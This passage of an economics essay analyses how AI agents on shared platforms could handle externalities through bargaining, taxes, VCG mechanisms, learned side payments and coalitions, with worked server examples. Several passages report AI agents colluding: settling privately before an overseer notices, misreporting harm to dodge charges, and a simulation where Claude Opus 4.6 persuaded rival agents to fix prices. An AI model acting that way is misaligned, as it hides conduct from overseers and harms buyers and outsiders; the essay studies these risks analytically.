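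In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose sending forfeited bonds either to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. If the money goes to the pool, the agent that would forfeit its bond and the agent it harmed share an interest in settling privately before an overseer notices.

### When the agents fight over rights

The arguments so far assume that everyone knows who holds the rights. MacKenzie and Ohndorf consider parties who first have to fight for them, for example through lawsuits or lobbying. In their main model, both sides spend money, the higher spender wins the right, and the two then bargain. A tax can help because it makes the right less valuable and so less worth fighting over.

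On the server, if A and B split the gains from a bargain equally, A ends with 38 if it holds the right and 8 if B does. B ends with 8 if it holds the right and −22 if A does. The right is therefore worth 30 to each of them, and in this model they spend a combined 30 on average competing for it. Their payoffs before this spending total 16 whoever holds the right, so total welfare averages −14.

With a tax of 4 paid to the treasury, the right is worth only 16 to each agent. The double correction lowers welfare by 4, but the agents spend 14 less on the fight. Welfare rises to −4, or to −12 if the treasury wastes its revenue. The result depends on how fiercely the agents compete and who gets the gains from bargaining, but it shows that a tax can be useful even when it leads to too few jobs.

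The planner can do much better if it can assign the right clearly at the start. The agents then agree through bargaining on four jobs, without fighting over the right, and welfare is 16. This works only if the owners can't profitably lobby the planner over the assignment, since otherwise they would fight over the right by lobbying.

### A default or a price

If A and B can bargain freely, the planner should set a default and no tax. Suppose the default lets A run three jobs and requires B's consent for more. A gains 5 from a fourth job and B loses 4, so A can pay B enough to agree to it. If the default is five jobs, B pays A to drop the fifth, which harms B more than it benefits A. The agents end up at four jobs whether the planner sets the default too low or too high.

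The default matters more when transaction costs are high. If the transaction cost is 5 and the default is three or five jobs, the agents keep it and lose only 1 from the maximum welfare. In the earlier example with the same transaction cost, they lost 4 when A held the whole right and 5 when B did. A planner that expects some bargains to fail should therefore set the default close to its best guess of the optimal number of jobs, instead of giving one side the whole right.

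When bargaining is hopeless, a price is often better than a fixed limit. If each job does 4 of harm, a tax of 4 per job is correct whatever A gains from its jobs, but a limit of four jobs is correct only for an agent with A's particular gains. A platform could use both limits and prices, setting default limits for pairs of agents that share a server and letting them trade, while charging a fee for writing to a database that thousands of agents use.

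## What a planner must find out and what bargainers conceal

A tax of 4 a job is right for the shared server only because each job costs B exactly 4. We have assumed so far that the planner knows that figure, but in practice B's owner knows it and the planner has to find it out. If each extra job did more harm than the one before, the right rate would also depend on how many jobs A should run, so the planner would need to know A's gains as well.

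In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek based his best-known argument against central planning on this problem. He argued that people each know their own circumstances and that nobody could collect all that knowledge in one place. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and its users buy less, though hardly any of them know what happened.

Hayek had markets with many buyers and sellers in mind. When A and B bargain over one server, they have no market price to guide them, and each can gain by hiding what it knows.

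### Paying for honest answers

A planner can ask B how much harm each job does. If the planner believes the answer and sets the tax accordingly, B will exaggerate, because a higher tax means fewer jobs and B pays nothing for the reduction.

The standard solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total gain. Without B, A would run six jobs and gain 36. If B's claim leads the planner to allow only four jobs, A gains 32, so B pays the difference of 4. The table shows B's outcome under different claims when its true loss is 4 per job.

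| Harm per job that B claims | Jobs allowed | B's payoff without the charge | B's payoff with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −24 | −24 |
| 2 | 5 | −20 | −21 |
| 4 (true) | 4 | −16 | −20 |
| 6 | 3 | −12 | −21 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −36 |

With the charge, B does best by telling the truth. The same rule keeps A honest about its gains, and A pays 16 for the harm to B.

The planner now collects 20, and A and B together end with −4. The planner can return money only in amounts that don't depend on the recipient's own claim, or the recipient would have a reason to lie again. The agents could also collude. If B claims no harm, neither agent pays anything, and they can then privately agree on four jobs and share 16. This collusion would be easier for AI agents that can bargain with little effort.

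William Vickrey had already found a more general limit, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) take as their starting point in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. No scheme can make honesty the best choice whatever the others do, always reach an efficient outcome and never need outside money. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet avoided this limit by requiring only that honesty be the best choice on average, provided the others are honest too. Their scheme is efficient and needs no outside money, but some agents may expect to do worse than they would with no deal.

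A planner that doesn't need consent can impose such a scheme anyway, but bargainers can't, because an agent that expects to lose from it will refuse to take part.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose A has the right to run one more job, and B wants to pay A not to. Only A knows what it would gain from the job, and only B knows what it would lose. The deal is worth making if B's loss exceeds A's gain.

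Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the agents make this deal exactly when it is worth making. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither agent can be sure that a deal is worthwhile.
- Either agent can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
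- Nobody outside the bargain puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling, auctions, mediators and anything else the agents might try. The proof handles them all at once by using the revelation principle. For any procedure, we can imagine a program that asks both agents for their true values and then bargains for each exactly as that agent would have. Neither agent has a reason to lie to the program, since it already uses the agent's own best strategy. So it is enough to show that no procedure based on honest reports can be fully efficient.

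Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments keep both agents honest but leave a shortfall. To keep B honest, the price B pays can't depend on B's own claim, so B pays A's gain, which is the lowest loss B could have claimed and still secured the deal. For the same reason, A receives B's loss. If A's gain is 0.3 and B's loss is 0.8, B pays 0.3, A receives 0.8, and somebody else has to add 0.5, which is the entire gain from the deal. An entry fee could cover the shortfall, but an agent that has almost no chance of a worthwhile deal would refuse to pay it.

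### What concealment costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the loss when A's gain and B's loss are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agents made every worthwhile deal, their combined gain would average 1/6, but this would require an outside subsidy that also averages 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best feasible rule is to make the deal only when B's loss exceeds A's gain by at least 1/4. The combined gain then averages 9/64, about 84% of the maximum.

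A simple game can achieve this. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if B's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which A asks for two-thirds of its gain plus 1/4, and B offers two-thirds of its loss plus 1/12. If A's gain is 0.3 and B's loss is 0.5, A asks for 0.45 and B offers about 0.42. They make no deal, although one would have been worth 0.2.

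Most bargaining does worse than this. If one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse, as with the single proposer in the formal-contract experiments, the average gain falls to 1/8. A fixed price of 1/2, which either agent can refuse, gives the same average gain.

| How the agents deal | Worthwhile deals made | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both values known | 100% | 100% |
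| Best feasible bargaining | 56% | 84% |
| One agent names the price | 50% | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 50% | 75% |

The agents lose many deals but a much smaller share of the gain, because the deals they miss are mostly the least valuable ones.

A fixed price is attractive because setting it takes little knowledge. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) shows that if both agents' values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the average of that distribution. This price secures at least half of the possible gain, and neither agent can benefit from misrepresenting its value. In the example above, a platform that knows only the average could use this price to come within about 9 percentage points of the best possible bargaining.

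The loss also depends on which values the buyer and seller might have. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, they trade only when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and they always trade in that case.

The theorem also assumes that agents conceal their values whenever doing so benefits them. Language models trained to be candid could do better than 84% if their owners kept using them, but they negotiate poorly under uncertainty, so they could also do much worse than that.

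### An ill-informed official against informed bargainers

The theorem shows that bargaining is imperfect, but so is planning. *Information and the Coase Theorem* (Farrell, 1987) asks whether bargaining over property rights at least beats some reasonable alternative, such as a "bumbling bureaucrat" who has to decide with limited information. *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem* (Robson and Skaperdas, 2002) summarizes this line of work as finding that a few simple facts are sometimes, but not always, enough for the official to choose correctly.

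If A's gain from the extra job and B's loss from it both lie between 0 and 1, an official who knows only those ranges can do no better than toss a coin, because banning the job is as likely to be wrong as right and gains nothing on average. But bargaining can secure 84% of the possible gain.

Suppose instead that B's loss lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It is usually larger than A's gain, so the official bans the job. The table shows how much welfare improves on average compared with letting A run the job.

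| Arrangement | Average improvement | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A has the right, best feasible bargaining | 0.473 | 91% |
| Official bans the job, no bargaining | 0.500 | 96% |
| B has the right, best feasible bargaining | 0.518 | 99% |
| Both values known | 0.521 | 100% |

The official now does better than the bargainers if A starts with the right. A deal is nearly always worth making, but the bargainers miss too many because B tries to hide how much it would pay and A how little it would accept. The official does better still by giving B the right and letting the two bargain, because A can then buy permission in the rare cases where A gains more than B loses.

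If B's loss lay between 1 and 2, it would always be at least as large as A's gain. The ban would always be correct, and so would a deal at a fixed price of 1, which both agents would accept. This fits Morduch and Klibanoff (1995), *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency*, which found that when agents have private information and can refuse a deal, bargaining is fully efficient only if the external effects are relatively large. When the effects are smaller, bargaining sometimes achieves nothing, even though everyone knows that a worthwhile agreement exists.

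*A theory of (de)centralization* (Klibanoff and Poitevin, 2022) compares the two approaches directly. One town runs a project that harms another, and the costs and benefits have the same general form as on the server. A central government can impose any size of project but has to rely on what the towns tell it. Alternatively, one town can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The central government does better than every version of this bargaining only if the harm is large and each town's costs and benefits vary little. Its best policy is then to ignore what the towns say and impose a uniform rule.

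Their government is weaker than it might be, however, because it can't commit to rewarding honest answers and so never uses payments to get them. A software platform could publish its payment rules as code and run them automatically, which would bring it closer to the planner in Maskin's *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (1994). According to Maskin, Farrell pointed out that a government can restore efficiency with a scheme like that of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, though the scheme may leave one party worse off than with no agreement.

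Maskin replied to Farrell that concealment is a problem of market power, not externalities. A lone buyer and a lone seller of an ordinary good would hide their values in the same way. This is a fair defence of bargaining in large markets, but it doesn't help two agents that can deal only with each other.

### Who should hold the right

When agents have private information, the initial assignment of rights affects how much they achieve together, as well as who pays. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston (2013) ask which assignment needs the smallest outside subsidy to make bargaining fully efficient. For two agents and one object, the subsidy is smallest when the object is given to the agent who is likely to value it more. This assignment is also best if the agents can't bargain at all.

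A planner can improve on this with a liability rule, which lets A run the job without B's consent if it pays a set price. Segal and Whinston show that the best price is B's expected loss. When both values lie between 0 and 1, the price is therefore 1/2, and A runs the job only if it gains more than that. Even without bargaining, this achieves 75% of the possible gain, as much as when A holds the right outright and one agent names the price.

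The liability rule is in effect a Pigouvian tax set at the average harm and paid to the victim. The planner needs to know only that average, and the agents can still bargain if they know more than the planner. However, Segal and Whinston found that a price close to 0 or 1 does worse than a price of exactly 0 or 1, which gives the right to A or B.

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that bargaining over a right can be fully efficient when its ownership is divided fairly evenly. An agent that owns half the right doesn't know whether it will end up buying the other half or selling its own. Exaggerating its value would help it as a seller but hurt it as a buyer. For example, A and B could each own half of a job slot and hold an auction for the whole. *The Coase Theorem, Private Information, and the Benefits of Not Assigning Property Rights* (Schmitz, 2001) goes further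 and gives an example in which bargaining works better if nobody has the right at the start.

### Agents that don't yet know their own values

Everything so far assumes that each agent at least knows its own value. But a new agent on a server may not know how much a job is worth or how badly the other agent's jobs will slow it down. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the Coase theorem for two agents that must learn both from experience.

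The setting is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of K actions and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. The upstream agent's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream agent's depends on both agents' actions, as B's does on the server.

The standard measure of learning is regret, the total reward an agent loses by not making the best choice in every round. An agent learns successfully if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Scheid and colleagues apply the same measure to welfare.

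If the agents lack "property rights", which here means the ability to pay each other, the upstream agent learns to take the action that is best for itself. If that action isn't best for both, the welfare loss grows in proportion to T, however well the downstream agent learns. In the server example, A would settle on six jobs and the pair would lose 4 every round.

Payments change this by letting the downstream agent offer, each round, to pay the upstream agent for taking a particular action. The smallest payment that works is the upstream agent's best average reward minus its average reward from that action. Getting A to cut back from six jobs to four takes a payment of 36 − 32 = 4, but B doesn't know this figure and A may not either.

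The downstream agent finds the right payments with an algorithm called BELGIC:

1. It picks an action and offers a payment halfway between the lowest and highest that might be needed. It repeats the offer for many rounds, so that the upstream agent has time to learn whether accepting is worthwhile.
2. If the upstream agent mostly accepts, the next offer is lower. If it mostly refuses, the next offer is higher. Each batch of rounds roughly halves the remaining range. On the server, B might offer 18, 9 and 4.5, which A accepts, then 2.25, which A refuses.
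3. After doing this for every action, the downstream agent adds a small margin to each payment. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find which pair of actions leaves it best off after the payment.

The last step also maximises welfare, because the payment exactly covers what the upstream agent gives up and leaves the downstream agent with the joint gain.

When both sides use a standard learning algorithm, the total welfare loss over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). At that rate, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Scheid and colleagues ran their ten-action simulation for 5 million rounds. Two software agents might interact that many times, though two companies negotiating a contract never would.

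The more serious limitation is that the upstream agent has to respond sincerely. The proof assumes that when an offer stays the same for long enough, this agent learns to accept it if accepting leaves it better off. A shrewder agent could refuse 4.5 for a while to make B believe that it needs more. It has a strong motive to do so, because under BELGIC the downstream agent keeps almost the whole gain. The result therefore shows that agents can bargain efficiently despite not knowing their values, but it doesn't solve the problem of agents that hide them.

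Helou extends the method to environments whose state changes, such as a server where today's jobs leave a backlog. The paying agent first estimates which payments will change the other agent's behaviour in each state, then uses those payments to steer it over the long run. Average welfare again approaches the maximum, under similar assumptions about how the other agent learns.

Other extensions that Helou reviews add more agents or weaken these assumptions. Scheid and colleagues (2025) showed that payments between neighbours can steer a tree-shaped network of agents to the best joint outcome. Widmer and colleagues (2025) had a mediator steer a large population of learners, so a planner can use these techniques too. The paying agent must assume something about how agents respond, because otherwise its loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied agents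 that deliberately mislead whoever is trying to learn about them.

### Could agents prove what they want?

AI agents might overcome the problem of concealed information in a way that people can't. An agent's owner could let others inspect its code and instructions, perhaps with a cryptographic proof that the agent runs on them.

If agents could prove their true values, much of the concealment might stop on its own. If A would gain 0.9 from the extra job, it would want to prove this to justify a high price. B would then infer that A gains less than 0.9 if it offers no proof, so A would also want to prove a gain of 0.8. This reasoning, which economists call unravelling, continues downwards until A stays silent only if it has almost nothing to gain.

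An agent that reveals its value when the other doesn't takes a risk, though. If A proves that its gain is 0.3, B can offer 0.31 and keep the rest. Both would be safer giving their values to a program that checks them and outputs only a price. With a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5, the program could set the price at 0.4 and save the deal that the agents lost in the game with simultaneous prices. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator if they can make their disclosures conditional on one another's.

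But an agent's instructions don't prove what its owner wants. B's owner could be willing to pay up to 8 for A to cut its jobs from six to four, yet instruct its agent never to pay more than 5. Proving that instruction would only make the bluff more convincing. If A's owner has told its agent to accept nothing below 7, both agents can prove that their instructions rule out a deal, although any payment between 4 and 8 would benefit both owners. Writing a limit into an agent's instructions is another way of naming a price, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies as long as the owners' values are private.

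To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the agents would need evidence of the values themselves that their owners can't easily fake. The server's logs could show how much A's jobs slow B's down, which is better evidence than most victims of pollution have. But they wouldn't show how much a delay matters to B's owner, who may be rushing to meet a deadline or may not need the results until next week. A planner could also use whatever the logs do show to set the tax without asking either agent.

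## Many parties, free riders and outsiders

Bargaining that works for two agents can fail for a larger group, even when every agent knows what all the others want. If A refuses to deal with B on the shared server, there is no deal. But if one agent in a group of six refuses, the other five may still reach an agreement, and the one that refused may benefit from it without paying. An agent that expects this has a reason to stay out.

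### Choosing whether to take part

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a voluntary agreement has two stages. Each agent first decides whether to take part, and then the participants bargain with one another. Dixit and Olson apply this to public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who didn't pay.

Suppose six agents on a platform would each gain 3 from a safeguard that blocks malicious messages for everyone. It costs 10, so buying it raises total welfare by 18 − 10 = 8. The agents that take part buy it if their combined gains cover the cost, which they split equally. Three participants would gain only 9, so at least four have to join.

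| Agents that join | Each participant ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.33 | no outsiders |

Four agents joining is an equilibrium. If one participant left, the other three wouldn't buy the safeguard, and the one who left would lose its 0.5. An outsider gets 3 without contributing, and joining would cut that to 1.

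Each of the four participants gains only 0.5, though, so any joining cost above that would keep them out. If joining cost each of them 0.6 in computing power and messages, they would end with −0.1 each, so they would stay out and nobody would buy the safeguard. The group would give up a gain of 8 because of joining costs that total 2.4. Dixit and Olson conclude that even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. If the safeguard cost 11.9, for example, a joining cost above 0.025 would be enough.

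The agents also have to settle which four will pay, since each would rather be one of the two outsiders. If they can't coordinate, each might join with some probability p. In equilibrium, p has to make joining and staying out equally attractive. Joining gains an agent 0.5 if exactly three others join, because it then makes the difference. It loses the agent 2 if four others join and 5/3 if all five do. This gives

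0.5 × 10p³(1 − p)² = 2 × 5p⁴(1 − p) + (5/3) × p⁵,

so p is about 0.32. At least four agents then join only about 8% of the time, and average welfare is about 0.7 instead of 8. With twelve agents and a safeguard that costs 20, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 180,000.

The contract theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues assumes a single proposer and avoids free riding because one rejection cancels the whole contract. The six agents could likewise agree to buy nothing unless everyone signs. Each would then get 1.33 by signing and nothing by refusing. But this works only if they can't renegotiate, because if one agent refused anyway, the other five could still gain 1 each by going ahead and would want to drop the condition.

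Hong and Lim tested the two-stage game on people in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016). The players fell short of full efficiency but did better than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups, where the predicted outcomes are worst. Letting them talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate. In another experiment, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, more players joined when members could set their own minimum contribution, but voluntary coalitions produced less cooperation than compulsory ones. AI agents may be less willing than people to join. In the token-budget experiment of Paliskara and colleagues, many agents in the larger teams never acted.

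A planner can charge all six agents 1.67 each and buy the safeguard, which leaves each agent with 1.33. Dixit and Olson also propose a form of coercion. The planner still has to find out whether the safeguard is worth its cost, and agents that expect to pay according to their stated value will understate it. The planner also needs authority over everyone who benefits. If the safeguard protects users of several platforms, each platform's operator would rather let another one pay.

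Coercion may be unnecessary if the only difficulty is choosing who pays. An organiser could draw four of the six agents by lot. Each would know that the purchase depends on its joining, so it would join voluntarily if joining costs less than 0.5. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that succeed only if enough members take part at a private cost. They find that a simple volunteer-based organisation is close to the best possible in large groups, and that good organisation can help considerably where an unorganised group would probably fail.

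### Waiting to buy access

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that excluding free riders may not be enough to discourage them, because an agent can stay out of the purchase and negotiate access later.

In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. The better cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while the cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the better cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 8. Suppose instead that family A waits for family B to buy a cable, and the two then bargain over access and split its value to A equally. B would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating, but the families' total gain falls from 16 to 15.

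If both families hold out, neither gets a cable. But A could avoid the loss by promising, before it leaves, to pay 1.5 towards a high-quality cable. B would then buy that cable, leaving B with 5.5 and A with 10.5. The original result depends on A being able to leave the talks without making a standing offer.

Larger groups also have trouble recruiting members. In one of Ellingsen and Paltseva's models, a founder recruits agents one at a time into a club that builds a shared good. Each new member improves the good, so the next agent costs more to recruit because it can gain more by staying outside and buying access later. The club ends up with at most two members however many agents there are. With ten agents, the club builds the good at 60% of the best quality if outsiders keep half the value of their access, and at 92% if they keep only a tenth. Exclusion therefore works fairly well when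 the club can charge outsiders nearly what access is worth to them.

The same economists, Paltseva and Ellingsen, reach a different result for pairs in a later model of negotiation. *Confining the Coase Theorem* finds that two agents reach an efficient outcome even if taking part is voluntary, while groups of three or more may provide too little of a public good. They suggest that collective ownership can prevent free riding. For example, if the six agents owned their platform jointly, the group could require anyone who used it to contribute to the safeguard. A planner could set up this ownership and leave the rest to bargaining.

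### When offers work against each other

Free riding usually gets worse as a group grows, but side payments can fail even between two agents. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let agents make binding offers before they play a game. Each agent announces what it will pay the other for every combination of actions. The agents know everything about the game, and making offers costs nothing. These offers are incentive schemes rather than contracts because they bind without the other agent's consent.

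In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can each contribute to a shared project at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent, and the second is worth another 3 to each. Without payments, neither contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium, and each gains 2 overall.

The first agent can do better by changing its offer to promise the second agent 1.1 for every contribution, including its own. The table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

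| Who contributes | No offers | Each pays the other 2 for contributing | First agent changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only the first | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only the second | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

By promising to pay the second agent if it contributes itself, the first agent cancels much of the reward that the second agent is offering it. The first agent now does better by not contributing, whatever the second does. The second agent contributes, because doing so leaves it with 0.1 instead of 0. The first agent's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while welfare falls from 4 to 3.

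The second agent can do the same, so each can secure almost 3 by choosing its offers well, since it can cancel any offer it dislikes by promising to pay the money back. Together they can earn at most 4, so they can't both get that much, and no pair of offers that leads both to contribute is stable. In this example, every equilibrium involves random offers and is inefficient.

The result depends on the payoffs. In another Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each, neither can gain by manipulating the offers, and cooperation is stable. Jackson and Wilkie also show that side payments can lead to the efficient outcome when only one party harms the other, as A harms B on the server.

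Adding a third agent can help remove the inefficiency, because an agent can then commit itself by promising a large sum to each of the other two if it misbehaves. Either of them would have to refund both sums to release it from this promise, after receiving only one. The third agent doesn't need a stake in the game and can just hold a deposit. But if all the agents except one can act together, they can cancel such promises, and the inefficiency may return.

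### Requiring consent and moving in small steps

The simplest fix is to require agents to accept the offers before they take effect. Ellingsen and Paltseva report that agents in Jackson and Wilkie's setting can reach the best outcome if they can sign agreements as well as make promises. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a version in which agents make offers and then vote on them. A single vote against cancels all the offers, and the agents play the original game.

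In one of their examples, each of two agents chooses A or B. If both choose A, they get 0 each, and if they choose differently, both get −2. If both choose B, the first agent gets 10 and the second gets −3. The best outcome is for both to choose B, but the first agent has to compensate the second. Without a vote, the first agent has little reason to offer much more than 1, because once it is going to choose B, the second agent would get −2 from A and, with a payment of 1, the same from B. The second agent would end up with about −2, which is worse than the 0 it had at the start. With a vote, the second agent can insist on a payment of 6, which gives the agents 4 and 3.

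Geffner and colleagues consider this power to cancel other agents' binding promises unrealistic in most settings. Their alternative is to let agents commit in small steps:

1. In each round, every agent can add binding promises, up to a fixed limit for each outcome. It can promise to pay another agent or to destroy some of its own payoff.
2. All the agents see the promises and vote on whether to continue.
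3. If they all agree, another round begins. If anyone objects, they play the game with the promises made so far.

With a limit of 1 per round, the first agent adds 1 to its promised payment in each of six rounds. The payoffs from both choosing B move from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2 after the first round, and to 4 and 3 after the sixth. If either agent deviates, the increases stop and both choose A, which gives each of them 0. The limit matters because a single large promise could make choosing A unattractive, which would remove the threat to choose it. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, small steps can achieve any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every agent better off than in an equilibrium of the original game.

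The proof doesn't guarantee that agents will choose such an equilibrium. They may disagree about how to divide the gain, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split. Somebody also has to enforce the limit on promises, which a platform could do easily if all payments went through it.

A planner that sets the payments itself has a similar problem if it can't control private offers. Jackson and Wilkie warn that agents may use side payments to undo an otherwise efficient scheme, much as A and B undid the correct tax by bargaining. A platform can refuse to process payments it hasn't approved, but the agents' owners may be able to pay each other elsewhere.

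### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies several of these arguments to firms that replace workers with AI. In its model, displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales across the industry. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

They illustrate this with seven firms. A task costs 1 in wages or 0.3 with AI, so automating it saves a firm 0.7, minus an integration cost that rises as the firm automates more. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining 0.7 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. Only a seventh of this loss, 0.05, falls on the firm that automated the task. Each firm therefore automates until the next task costs 0.65 to integrate, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the firms maximised their joint profit,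 they would stop at 35%.

When firms automate 65% of tasks, workers' income is 54.5% of its original level instead of 75.5%, and the firms' gain from automation falls from about 0.061 per job to 0.016. Automating that much is still each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so knowing that it leaves both workers and firms worse off doesn't change a firm's decision.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't solve this. Severance pay makes automation less attractive and supports some spending, but most of the lost sales hurt other firms, which aren't part of the bargain. They also note that the externality disappears if severance fully replaces the lost income. A worker with the right to refuse dismissal would ask for at least that much, which is 0.7 in this example. Automating a task gains a firm at most 0.65, so no firm would pay that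 and every worker would stay. The conclusion that bargaining can't solve the problem therefore depends partly on who holds the right to the job.

Bargaining between firms addresses the right externality, but the paper argues that it faces four obstacles. A firm that promises restraint gains by breaking its promise. The harm is spread over too many firms for any pair to negotiate about it. Firms can't verify how much their rivals automate. And automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a cheat later doesn't undo the damage.

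They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This is true of unenforceable promises, but a binding contract with fines would change the incentives, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Christoffersen and colleagues. Free riding would still be a problem. If one firm left an agreement among all seven, the other six would automate 40% of their tasks and the leaver 65%, and the leaver's gain would rise from 0.061 to 0.091 per job. By the same calculation, any group of more than three firms has a member that would gain by leaving.

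Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result. In the example the tax is 0.30, which lowers every firm's automation rate to 35%. The tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals can't see, and the revenue could pay for retraining. If retraining helps displaced workers recover more of their income, the right tax falls over time.

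The paper describes the tax as the only policy that works, but compares it with just five others, including a universal basic income and a tax on profits. In its model, a legal limit of 35% on automation would work too. The tax of 0.30 is right only if the goal is to maximise the firms' joint profit, which the paper chose in order to show that even a planner who ignored workers would intervene. If workers' income counts as much as profit, the best level of automation in this example is zero and the tax would have to be 0.65.

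The model has one industry, one period and identical firms. In its basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and wages are fixed. Relaxing these last two assumptions usually narrows the gap without closing it. The result depends more on the assumption that displaced workers recover only part of their lost income. If they found better-paid jobs instead, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, so governments may have to bargain over a common tax and face the free-rider problem themselves.

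### Deals at other people's expense

The firms in this model always sell the same quantity, so when spending falls, only the price changes. The lower price hurts the firms but helps anyone who still buys from them, and the comparison of profits and wages omits this gain. If the firms agreed to automate less, they would also keep their prices up, and their customers would have no say in the agreement.

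Efficient bargaining only means that the parties do as well as possible together. In the chip-trading game of Hughes and colleagues, two players who made a deal gained only what the third player lost. Price-fixing is worse because outsiders lose more than the parties gain. Suppose two sellers with no costs face buyers who want 20 − p units at price p. Competition drives the price to 0, and the buyers gain 200. If both sellers charge 10, they earn 100 together, but the buyers gain only 50, so total welfare falls from 200 to 150.

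Jackson and Wilkie show that binding side payments can hold such a cartel together. Each seller promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts a rival that is charging 10. A seller that charges slightly less than 10 takes the whole market and earns almost 100, but after paying 50 it has no more than its share of the cartel's profit, so neither seller undercuts and neither has to pay.

AI agents can also fix prices without a binding contract. In early 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise its bank balance, persuaded competing agents to coordinate their prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude spontaneously. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Jussi Keppo, Tsoukalas and others, January 2026), which they also cite, found that collusion among language-model agents weakens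 when the agents differ in patience or access to data. Markets where most sellers use similar agents may therefore be the most vulnerable to collusion.

In principle, the buyers could join the bargaining. They lose 150 from the cartel and the sellers gain only 100, so the buyers could pay the sellers to compete and still be better off. But if there are a thousand buyers, each loses only 0.15 on average and would rather let the others pay. Cheaper negotiation makes it easier to contact them all, but it doesn't remove this incentive to free ride.

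A planner can refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts and, if it can detect collusion, punish sellers who collude without a contract. It also has to include the buyers' welfare in its objective. Many of the planners in the earlier experiments maximised the total payoff of the agents in the game. If those agents were the two sellers, such a planner would lead them to charge 10, because that price maximises their joint profit. A platform that takes a percentage of its sellers' profits would have the same incentive.

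## Hold-up: investing before the price is settled

When A and B bargain over the server, A can still change the number of jobs it runs. Often, though, one agent has to spend money before settling the price. A supplier might adapt a machine to a customer's factory before they agree on what the customer will pay. The customer can then offer far less than the supplier spent, because nobody else wants the adapted machine. This is called hold-up, in which one party captures the return on its partner's investment by bargaining after the partner has sunk the cost. A supplier that expects hold-up won't adapt the machine, even if the work would create more value than it costs.

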